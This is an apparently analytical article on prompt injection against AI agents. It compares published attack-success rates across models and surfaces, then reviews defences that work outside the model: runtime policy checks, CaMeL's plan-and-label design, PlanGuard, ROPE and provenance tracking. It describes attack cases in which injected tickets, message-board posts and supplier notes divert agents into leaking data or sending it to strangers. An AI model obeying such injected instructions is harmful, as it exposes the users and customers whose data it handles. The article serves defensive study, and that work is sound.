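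With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5% within 15 attempts. This can't be compared directly with Opus 5's score because Astra was tested on a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, which seems to be harder, at least for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set and 20.0% on the one Anthropic used.

The outside test also ranks OpenAI's models differently from the company's own. The table shows the three versions of GPT-5.6.

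| Model | OpenAI's test: single indirect attacks that succeeded | Gray Swan: at least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

Luna did best on OpenAI's test and worst on Gray Swan's, so a developer choosing among these models would draw opposite conclusions about Luna from the two tests. However, the differences in the middle column are small, and the tests differ in their scenarios as well as their attacks.

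### Different surfaces, different results

A surface is the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a web browser or a set of coding tools. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on three surfaces and gave attackers several attempts at each scenario. The table shows results with extended thinking, where the model wrote out its reasoning before acting.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with at least one success |
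|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards also differed. For coding and graphical interfaces, Anthropic used probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. For the browser, it used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The zero in the last row is therefore the result for Opus 5 with the strongest protection Anthropic offers for its browser products.

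A model that resists attacks well on one surface may not do so on another. Mythos 5 came close to Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attacks on it succeeded. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but only 0.93% of browser attacks on it succeeded.

Extended thinking doesn't have a consistent effect either. Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, was easier to divert in the browser when it used extended thinking (31.5% of attempts, compared with 17.8% without) but harder to divert when coding (7.03%, compared with 17.44%).

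### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 working in a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be

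1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰

This is too close to 100% for any test to tell the difference. The reported figure is more than 20 points lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

Suppose there are only two scenarios, one where the attack works 35.6% of the time and one where it never works. The average success rate for a single attempt is 17.8%, the same as for Opus 4.6. After 200 attempts on each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the first scenario and has still failed in the second, so the success rate after 200 attempts is 50%, and more attempts won't raise it.

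In general, if pᵢ is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i, the expected share of scenarios with at least one success after k attempts is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

over all the scenarios. When the scenarios differ, this average is always lower than the result of putting the average chance into the formula. The same pattern appears in other tests.

| Model and test | One attempt | Reported after more attempts | If attempts were independent and scenarios equally hard |
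|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last row is the least informative because rounding the single-attempt rate to 0.2% could explain much of the gap.

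A rate of 78.6% would match success in 11 of 14 scenarios. Anthropic later tested Opus 5 on 14 graphical-interface scenarios, so it may have used the same number for Opus 4.6. The other three scenarios weren't necessarily safe, because an attack with a 0.1% chance of working on each attempt would have an 82% chance of failing 200 times in a row.

Averages can hide a serious weakness in a single scenario. The 0.54% for Opus 5 in a graphical interface corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. Successes in the coding tests were also concentrated, but less so. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, compared with about 27 if the successes had been spread evenly by chance.

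So 0.54% isn't a reliable estimate of any one company's risk. If its agent's work resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded, the risk per attempt could be more than ten times higher, and if it resembles one of the others, the risk could be close to zero. An attacker who finds a weak scenario also has no reason to try the rest.

### Progress since February

The clearest trend is in graphical interfaces, where comparable figures exist for three versions of Opus, all tested with extended thinking and up to 200 attempts per scenario.

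| Model | Successful single attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% (7 of 14) | 57.1% (8 of 14) |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 7.1% (1 of 14) |

For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the second column is the average over all attempts. With Opus 4.8, the attacker succeeded in one more scenario when the safeguards were on. This is probably chance, since the safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts to 5.11%. The attacker may also have changed between the February tests and the later ones. Even so, these details can't easily explain a fall from 17.8% to 0.54%.

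Opus 5 also resisted attacks in the browser better than Opus 4.8 did. Without safeguards, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 3.70%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

Coding attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against the older Opus 4.6. In February, an attack on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of coding attacks succeeded, with at least one success in 23 of 40 scenarios. Opus 4.8 may be easier to divert, but a harder test is the more likely explanation, because Anthropic's coding tests now use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that keeps improving as it finds weaknesses.

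The attacker's earlier practice may also explain part of the improvement from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 on the coding test. Gray Swan's attacker practised on an earlier group of models, which Anthropic doesn't list, before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that group, the attacker had a chance to learn its weaknesses but not those of Opus 5.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

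A fixed test uses attacks collected before the model is tested. It is easy to repeat, and every model faces the same texts, but none of them were written to target the new model. Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed test. Anthropic warns that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because it was one of the models that participants attacked in the original competition. The other models in the comparison had an advantage because they faced attacks written for different models.

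Fixed tests also become easier for newer models. Anthropic stopped using an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own tests for the same reason. A model with a near-perfect score on an old test may resist injections in general, or only the kinds in the test.

Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, which shows that a fixed test can greatly underestimate the worst case. The study tested added defences rather than the current models, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would fail as badly.

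In a more recent example, 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's usual test. OpenAI also built an environment in which an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised this environment to bring out the behaviour it was looking for. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

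Neither 52% nor 3.77% is an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use. The 52% comes from a single environment, the message board, which OpenAI designed to be difficult. But the 3.77% on the usual test would not have led anyone to expect the model to obey strangers on a message board about half the time.

Adaptive tests can make an agent look less secure than it is in practice. In Anthropic's tests, attackers could practise on the scenarios and try up to 200 times in each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. For most companies, the risk from an ordinary attacker is probably lower than the adaptive figures. A patient attacker who can buy the same agent and practise on it privately is closer to the test conditions.

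### Has anyone solved the problem for browsers?

Browser agents are hard to protect. Anthropic notes that injected instructions can arrive through any page, advertisement or embedded document, and that a browser agent can do a lot of damage by filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and concluded that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

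Seven months later, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder took this as a sign that Anthropic may have solved browser-based prompt injection, and contrasted it with OpenAI's pessimism.

Good evidence supports that reading. Professional attackers wrote the injections, and Anthropic never used the environments in training and chose them so that the agent always saw the injected text. Opus 5 had ten chances to fail in each scenario, both with and without extended thinking. With auto mode on, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also didn't fail in any scenario, and Opus 4.8 failed in only one.

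However, much of this result is due to auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks diverted Opus 5 at least once in 11 scenarios. The effect is clearer with Mythos 5, where auto mode reduced the share of successful attempts from 29.7% to zero. Since a model that is diverted in nearly a third of attempts without auto mode can score zero with it, that score doesn't show that a model has learned to tell instructions from data. A developer who uses Opus 5 in a different browser product, without auto mode, shouldn't expect every attack to fail.

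Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, but the attacks it describes were already in the test environments, and it doesn't report that anyone revised them to get past auto mode. An attacker who practised against both the probes and the classifier might succeed more often. Anthropic usually pays members of the public to attack its latest model, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published these results.

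A sample of 129 scenarios is also too small to rule out a failure rate of one in 50. If 2.3% of all scenarios of this kind were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. The test provides less evidence about websites that differ from the ones Anthropic built.

The test also covers only injected instructions, so a browser agent with a perfect score could still be fooled by false data, such as the planted review that misled Claude in Chrome.

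OpenAI and The Decoder also use different standards. For OpenAI, "fully solved" would mean that no injection works, and no finite number of tests can establish that, for the same reasons that a prompt can't guarantee it. The Decoder's standard is closer to an acceptably low failure rate. Anthropic's result is good evidence that a strong model with outside safeguards can meet The Decoder's standard on a demanding test. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, and Anthropic's coding results support OpenAI's caution, since attackers still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios with the probes on.

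Whether a low rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. A company might accept one failure in 500 from an agent that summarises articles, but not from one that pays invoices.

### From test results to real attacks

None of these percentages measures how often attackers divert agents in everyday use. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures give the share of attacks that succeed in test environments, not the probability of a breach. Estimating the number of real diversions would also require knowing how often agents encounter injected text. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, an injected web page read by 100,000 agents would divert about 200 of them.

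This calculation is rough because it assumes that the test rate applies to every agent that reads the page, but it explains why a low rate can still attract attackers. Publishing a page costs about the same whether ten agents read it or 100,000, and the attacker doesn't need to know who owns the agents.

Attempts are also easier to count than harm. A security company can scan emails and web pages for injected text, but finding it doesn't show that any agent read or obeyed it, so a count of attempts will exceed the number of successful attacks. A count of confirmed victims may be too low, because a diverted agent's actions can look legitimate in the logs. Researchers carried out the disclosed attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Comet, so these don't help to estimate the number of attempts or victims.

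Cost estimates don't show how common the attacks are either. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. An average like this covers only breaches that someone identified and priced. It can be high even if such breaches are rare, and multiplying it by a success rate from a system card would not give a company's expected loss.

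## What can be enforced outside the model?

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls can block any of them, whatever led the model to request it. Developers use this either to check each action just before it happens or to limit what the agent may do before it reads any untrusted content.

### Rules that take the path into account

A runtime check is a rule that software outside the model applies to a proposed action before carrying it out. Kaptein and colleagues define a function πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ) that gives the probability that the action would break rule j. (Here π stands for a rule, not for how the agent chooses actions.) The table shows the four inputs for the support agent.

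| Input | What it contains | In the support-ticket run |
|---|---|---|
| A | the agent's identity, with its registered purpose, owner, risk class and tools | the support agent, registered to answer customers |
| P | the steps completed so far | ticket retrieved, account looked up, reply drafted and checked |
| s\* | the type and input of the proposed step | an email, with its address and text |
| Σ | shared facts about all the organisation's agents | which agents have read which kinds of data |

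The output of s\* is missing because the step hasn't happened yet, so the software can still prevent it. A company that uses someone else's agent may receive only a log of completed steps. It can apply the same rules to the log, but only to detect violations.

Σ is needed when no single path contains the violation. In one of the paper's examples, a bank must keep its advisers apart from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so a rule applied to only one agent's path would not detect the violation.

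Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the execution path and checks only the agent and the type of action. If the support agent has no permission to export the customer list, it can't do so, whatever instructions a ticket contains. But the agent needs permission to look up accounts and send emails, so access control allows both actions on every run, even when a stranger's instructions led to the email.

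Kaptein and colleagues require every rule to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same result and an auditor can reproduce any decision later. A developer can still ask a model to judge a proposed action, but that judgement counts as another step in the path. For most rules, the software doesn't have to reread the whole path each time, because it can keep a few running facts, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far and whether a person has given approval.

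### Scoring one email

Several rules may apply to the same action. The paper combines their results into one score:

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

Suppose the company grades its data from 0 to 4 for sensitivity, and the account record has grade 3. One rule applies to any action that sends data outside the company. It divides the highest grade the agent has read by the top of the scale, so it returns 3/4 = 0.75 for the email. A second rule requires a person's approval before a high-risk agent does anything external, and it returns 1 if the path contains no approval. If the company has classed the support agent as high-risk, the scores are:

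- without approval, v = 1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 1) = 1
- with approval, v = 1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0) = 0.75

A single rule that returns 1 is enough to make the total 1, whatever the other rules return.

The software then passes the action by carrying it out, blocks it by ending the task, or steers it by adding a step that reduces the risk and scoring the action again. Here it would steer by asking an employee to approve the email. The approval would become part of the path, and v would fall from 1 to 0.75. Whether 0.75 is low enough depends on a threshold the company has to choose. Blocking every action would prevent all violations but also all useful work, so Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a company set a limit on expected violations and get as much useful work done as it can within that limit.

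These scores look more precise than they are. The 0.75 is a ratio of two grades that the company made up, and nobody has measured how often such emails turn out to be leaks. The formula for v gives the probability of breaking at least one rule only if the risks are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, even if all ten are about the same risk.

The sensitivity rule also returns 0.75 whether the email goes to the account holder or a stranger. Either the employee who approves the email has to notice a wrong address, or the company needs another rule that compares the address with the one in the account record. For injected tickets, the paper suggests a rule that blocks any use of personal data until the path includes a step that checks for such data. That rule can confirm that the check took place, but its value depends on how good the check is.

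The paper offers a clear way to write rules down, but it reports no experiments, so there is no evidence of how many attacks the rules would stop. Two of its authors also work at Kyvvu, the company whose platform it describes. Qin and colleagues' comparison of a runtime guard with a policy in a prompt is better evidence that checks like these can help.

Some evidence suggests that checks outside the model can be fast. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent. It reduces each one to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "support agent, send, account record", and looks for rules that apply. If no rule permits the action, or if the check fails, the prototype blocks it. In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds.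 The stored rules contain no history of the agent's session, so this timing doesn't cover rules that depend on what the agent did earlier.

The prototype can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, it can let an agent install software on condition that the agent notifies the head of security, and raise an alarm if the notification doesn't arrive in time. A support desk could use the same method to let an agent pay a refund but require it to report the refund to the accounts team.

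### Sources, sinks and web links

OpenAI's analysis of sources and sinks also fits the support agent. The source is the ticket, which lets a stranger influence the agent, and the sink is the email tool, which can send data out. Removing either would prevent this leak, but the agent could then no longer read tickets or no longer answer them, so the company has to restrict how the agent combines the two.

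Opening a link is an easily overlooked sink. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a web address can carry data as well as a destination. Websites commonly record the addresses visitors request, so an agent can leak information just by opening a page. In a harmless example from an OpenAI help page, a link to a car search reveals to the search company that the user lives in London.

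Safe Url, OpenAI's check on information leaving a conversation, also covers page visits in OpenAI's browser, Atlas, and searches by its research agent. When it blocks a transmission, the agent receives an instruction to finish the task another way. According to OpenAI, most attempts to extract data fail earlier because the model refuses, and Safe Url is for cases where the attacker gets the model to comply.

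Asking users to confirm every link would be tiresome, so ChatGPT uses what OpenAI already knows from scanning the web to decide when to ask. If a website has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to that site.

A similar check on the support agent would compare each outgoing email with the account record. It would catch the leak but also block most legitimate replies, since a reply about a bill usually contains account data. Knowing where the recipient's address came from would help, because an address from the company's own records is probably fine, while one that appears only in the ticket is suspicious. The path shows that the agent read both the records and the ticket, but not which of them supplied the address.

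### Planning before reading

A fixed plan keeps the ticket from choosing the agent's actions, because the agent settles them before it opens the ticket.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build agents so that untrusted text, once the agent has read it, cannot trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

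The strictest design allows the model only to pick from a list of ready-made actions, and never shows it the results. A customer-service agent built this way might send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings. Text injected into the results can't affect the model because it never reads them, but this also means it can't do tasks that depend on the results, such as explaining a bill.

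In a looser design, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant commits to two actions, reading the calendar and emailing John. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient. It can still change the body of the email, because that text comes from the calendar.

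In 2023, Willison proposed the design that later systems developed most. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between the two models under names such as $ADDRESS. The privileged model can instruct the software to send a reply to $ADDRESS without seeing the address itself, so text hidden in that value can't influence it.

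### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) turns the plan into a computer program and adds origin tracking. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts work together. Suppose an employee asks the support agent to answer the billing question in ticket 52 and send the reply to the account holder.

**The privileged model plans.** It reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified program for this request might be:

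```
ticket   = get_ticket(52)
question = ask_reader("What is the billing question?", ticket)
account  = get_account(ticket.customer_id)
reply    = ask_reader("Answer the question.", question, account)
send_email(account.email, reply)
```

**An interpreter runs the program.** It is ordinary software and makes the tool calls itself. It stores the ticket in a variable that the privileged model never reads.

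**The quarantined model reads the ticket.** Each call to `ask_reader` sends it some text and a question. If the stranger's instructions mislead it, the most it can do is return a bad value for `question` or `reply`.

**The interpreter labels every value.** The labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, record where the value came from and who may read it. A value made from other values depends on all their sources:

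| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket` | an outside writer | support staff and the person who wrote it |
| `account` | the company's records | support staff and the account holder |
| `reply` | the ticket, the account record and the quarantined model | only people allowed to read everything it draws on |

The interpreter checks each tool call. For each sensitive tool, the developer writes a rule as a short function that takes the call's arguments and their labels and returns allow or deny. The rule for the email tool might require that the recipient is allowed to read everything in the message. A reply to a customer who wrote the ticket and holds the account would pass.

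The privileged model wrote the program without reading the ticket, so the stranger's instructions can't change which tools it calls or add a second email. But suppose the privileged model had written a worse plan, which had the quarantined model find the reply address in the ticket. The quarantined model might return the stranger's address, and the agent would then make the expected call with the wrong argument. The email tool's rule would block that call, because the label on the account record doesn't allow the stranger to read it.

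Untrusted data can still affect which action in the plan the agent takes. If the plan is to pay a refund when a parcel is lost and open an enquiry otherwise, a delivery record that has been altered to show the parcel as lost triggers the refund.

The guarantee that labels provide depends on the rules that use them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal model of a system like CaMeL, in which changing untrusted data cannot change any value that passes a trust check. In its example, the rule for sending an email requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted address. The guarantee therefore covers what the email contains but not who receives it, so this rule would not suit a support desk.

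CaMeL checks its rules while the program is running, so it may discover a problem only after doing most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues added an earlier check that examines the program before it makes any tool call. Their software works out the routes the program could take and tests each one against the rules. One rule is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every route", and "tainted" means the value depends on an untrusted source. The rule rejects any plan that could send money when the recipient or the amount came from such a source. For the support agent, it would rule out a refund to a bank account named in a ticket. When a plan fails, the software shows the privileged model the route that broke the rule so that the model can write a better plan.

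This method can also express rules about what must eventually happen, such as a rule that the agent must close every ticket it opens. A check on a single tool call can't easily express such a rule, because no single call breaks it.

### Measuring security and usefulness together

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the figures for injected instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments: a workplace with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. In the bank, for example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants money sent to another account. By June 2026 the benchmark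 had more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program checks the environment to see whether the bill has been paid and whether the attacker has received any money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

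AgentDojo reports three figures:

- utility without an attack, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, since an agent that does nothing also blocks every attack. On AgentDyn, the benchmark with more open-ended tasks, CaMeL let no attacks succeed but also completed no tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive rules written for each environment.

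CaMeL does much better on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks there while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to teams in which one agent delegates to others, and ran it with five models. Without CaMeL, the attacker succeeded in 12.9% of test cases. The rate fell to 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL separately, and to zero with a version that also tracks untrusted data passed between agents.

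Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules on tool calls, so these results come from the fixed plans. The labels would matter more against attacks that leave the plan intact and change an argument. The version that tracked data between agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models, which seem to be better at writing a whole program in advance. In a separate test with a database, the agents still answered every ordinary query correctly and CaMeL stopped all five attempted attacks, though five attempts are too few to show much about rare failures.

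### Comparing an ordinary agent with a plan

CaMeL replaces the usual loop in which the model reads a result and then decides what to do next. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) keeps that loop and adds an isolated second model, the planner, which reads only the user's request and the list of tools. The planner lists the actions it predicts the task will need. The agent then works as usual, still reading untrusted text, while software compares each action it proposes with the planner's list.

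| The agent proposes | What happens |
|---|---|
| an action on the list, with the same arguments | the software allows it |
| a tool that isn't on the list | the software blocks it |
| a tool on the list, with different arguments | another model decides whether the difference is harmless |

If a ticket led the support agent to export the customer list, the software would block the call, because answering a billing question doesn't require an export. An email to the stranger is harder to block. The planner's list includes an email but can't include the customer's address, because the agent hasn't looked it up yet, so even a correct reply differs from the planner's list. The last model therefore has to evaluate the email. Its input includes the agent's stated reason for sending it, which the agent wrote after reading the ticket, so the stranger's text may influence the evaluation indirectly.

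Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark than AgentDojo, with 1,054 test cases. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero, and the system wrongly blocked 1.49% of legitimate actions. When they removed the judging model and blocked every mismatch, still no attacks succeeded, but the system wrongly blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The judging model therefore keeps the agent usable, and in this test it didn't let any attacks through.

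Gong and Deng told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool result, so that the defence had something to stop. The 72.8% is therefore not a natural rate of failure. InjecAgent also has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so comparing tool names probably catches many of its attacks. The benchmark is weaker evidence about attacks that use the expected tool with a different address or amount.

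### Tracing each argument

A system can check where a changed argument came from instead of asking a model about it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets out three requirements. Each sensitive argument must come from a source with the authority to set it. If the content is something that other software will execute, such as a database command or a change to a program, the exact effect of the action must be authorised. Something trusted must also have authorised the agent to make the call at all.

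The last requirement covers a case the other two miss. A ticket might cause the support agent to send a correct refund to the correct customer a second time. Every argument would be right, but nobody authorised a second payment. In Santos-Grueiro's system, a permission is tied to one specific action and expires when the software uses it, so the second refund would fail.

This system can still use untrusted text in limited ways. Trusted code can extract a value from the text, check it and release it for one particular argument. The support agent could take the month "March" from a ticket and use it to look up an invoice, but that release wouldn't allow text from the ticket to determine who receives an email. The agent can also quote text without giving it any authority. If a ticket contains the word "approved", the agent may copy it into a note, but not into the field that records an approval.

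Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes. Under the full set of checks, the software allowed 204 actions, all of which had the required authority. The agents completed 199 tasks safely, but that figure combines six test conditions, so it doesn't measure the full system's utility. In the more informative coding test, agents completed 231 of 400 tasks (58%), again with no unauthorised actions. In 73 of the other runs the software couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 it didn't authorise the action, and in 35 it authorised the action but the result didn't solve the task.

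The models often proposed actions they weren't authorised to take. In one set of adversarial tests, 196 of 300 proposals had an unauthorised value in a sensitive argument, but none of these was carried out. The system's security therefore didn't depend on the model resisting the attacks. However, an action counted as unauthorised only if it broke the policy, so a mistake in the policy wouldn't appear in these figures.

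### Rules that depend on the request

Whether a source has authority can depend on what the user asked for. An agent can rightly use an address from a colleague's email when the user asked it to, but the same address is suspicious if the user never mentioned that colleague. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the rules separately for each task.

Before deployment, someone lists the sensitive arguments of every tool that can change something or send data out, and gives each a default rule. When a request arrives, a model called the router reads it, along with trusted facts about the user's account, and adjusts the rules. It never reads tool results. A rule can accept values from three kinds of trusted place:

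- the user's request, or the user's own identity as the platform records it
- a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as a particular sender's email address
- the user's own records, in fields that outsiders can't edit

While the agent works, separate software marks each piece of text with its origin. It relies on the platform's information and ignores what the text claims about itself, so a ticket that begins by announcing that it comes from the account holder gains nothing. When the agent proposes a call that could do harm, the software allows it only if

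xₚ ∈ Admₜ(p) for every sensitive argument p

Here xₚ is the proposed value and Admₜ(p) is the set of values that the rule for p accepts at step t. The rules stay the same throughout the task, but the set can grow as the agent reads more trusted text. This is the main difference from a fixed plan, because the agent can discover an address halfway through and change its next steps.

For ticket 52, the router could accept a reply address from the company's account records, provided that outsiders can't edit that field. When the agent looks up the account, the address enters the accepted set and the reply goes out. The software rejects the stranger's address because it appears only in the ticket. The whole address must match literally, so having joann@shop.com in the records doesn't make ann@shop.com acceptable.

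Ma and colleagues prove that a value that appears only in text an attacker could write can't reach an argument whose rule restricts its origin. They also prove that rewording an attack can't change the decision about a given value, because the software doesn't interpret the untrusted text. This second property addresses the weakness in prompts that adaptive attacks exploit. The proofs assume that the platform's information about origins is accurate, that the trusted records start out clean, and that the list of sensitive arguments is complete. They don't cover free text that the agent has to compose itself, such as the body of an email.

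The researchers tested ROPE on three of AgentDojo's four environments, with 389 test cases per model. The attack success rate was 3.7% with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 4.6% with Qwen3-235B. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 58.9% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 58.6%. When an automated attacker revised its texts against ROPE while it was running, the attack success rate rose by at most 0.4 percentage points.

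*AgentDyn* (2026), a harder test of usefulness, found that GPT-4o completed far fewer of the benchmark's tasks with a defence than without one. The table shows ROPE's results on this benchmark. Attack success is the share of the 560 test cases per model in which the attack succeeded, averaged with equal weight across three environments.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ROPE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ROPE |
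|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

All four models are much easier to divert than the best current ones. The table is good evidence that outside checks can protect a weak model, but a company using a stronger model would gain less security and might still lose some utility.

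Ma and colleagues also replaced the router with fixed rules to see how much the request mattered. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, requiring every sensitive value to appear in the request stopped all attacks but cut the share of completed tasks to 18.3%. Accepting any value that existed in the environment raised that share to 35.0% but let 30.6% of attacks succeed. With the router, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks and 0.3% of attacks succeeded.

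The router is a language model and can choose a rule that is too loose. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. With cheaper routers, up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. A developer can prevent this by letting the router tighten the default rules but not loosen them. No attacks succeeded under that restriction, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed only 15.0–18.3% of tasks.

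## Where does enforcement outside the model stop working?

A check outside the model evaluates each action using the facts it receives. If those facts are the same on an intended path and a diverted one, the check gives the same result for both.

### Diverted paths that satisfy the rule

For example, Kaptein and colleagues suggest a rule for injected tickets that blocks any use of personal data until the execution path contains a check for it. The support agent could run that check on each ticket before it looks up the account.

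| Step | Ordinary ticket | Ticket with a stranger's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieve the ticket | a question about a bill | the question and the instructions |
| 2. Check for personal data | done | done |
| 3. Look up the account | account record | account record |
| 4. Draft a reply | an answer about the bill | the data the stranger asked for |
| 5. Send the reply | to the customer | to the stranger |

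The rule allows every step in both columns. It catches an agent that skips the check, but it applies regardless of the check's result. Requiring the check to find no personal data wouldn't help much, because a request for someone else's account data may contain none. Other rules about the order of steps have the same weakness, because a data-flow diversion doesn't change that order.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that also gets past more detailed checks. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions injected into a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into its report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.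 Sending the report breaks the user's restriction only because of the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

Their remedy is to track the origins of files, so that a new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. Before the report goes out, a monitor checks the report's sources against the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

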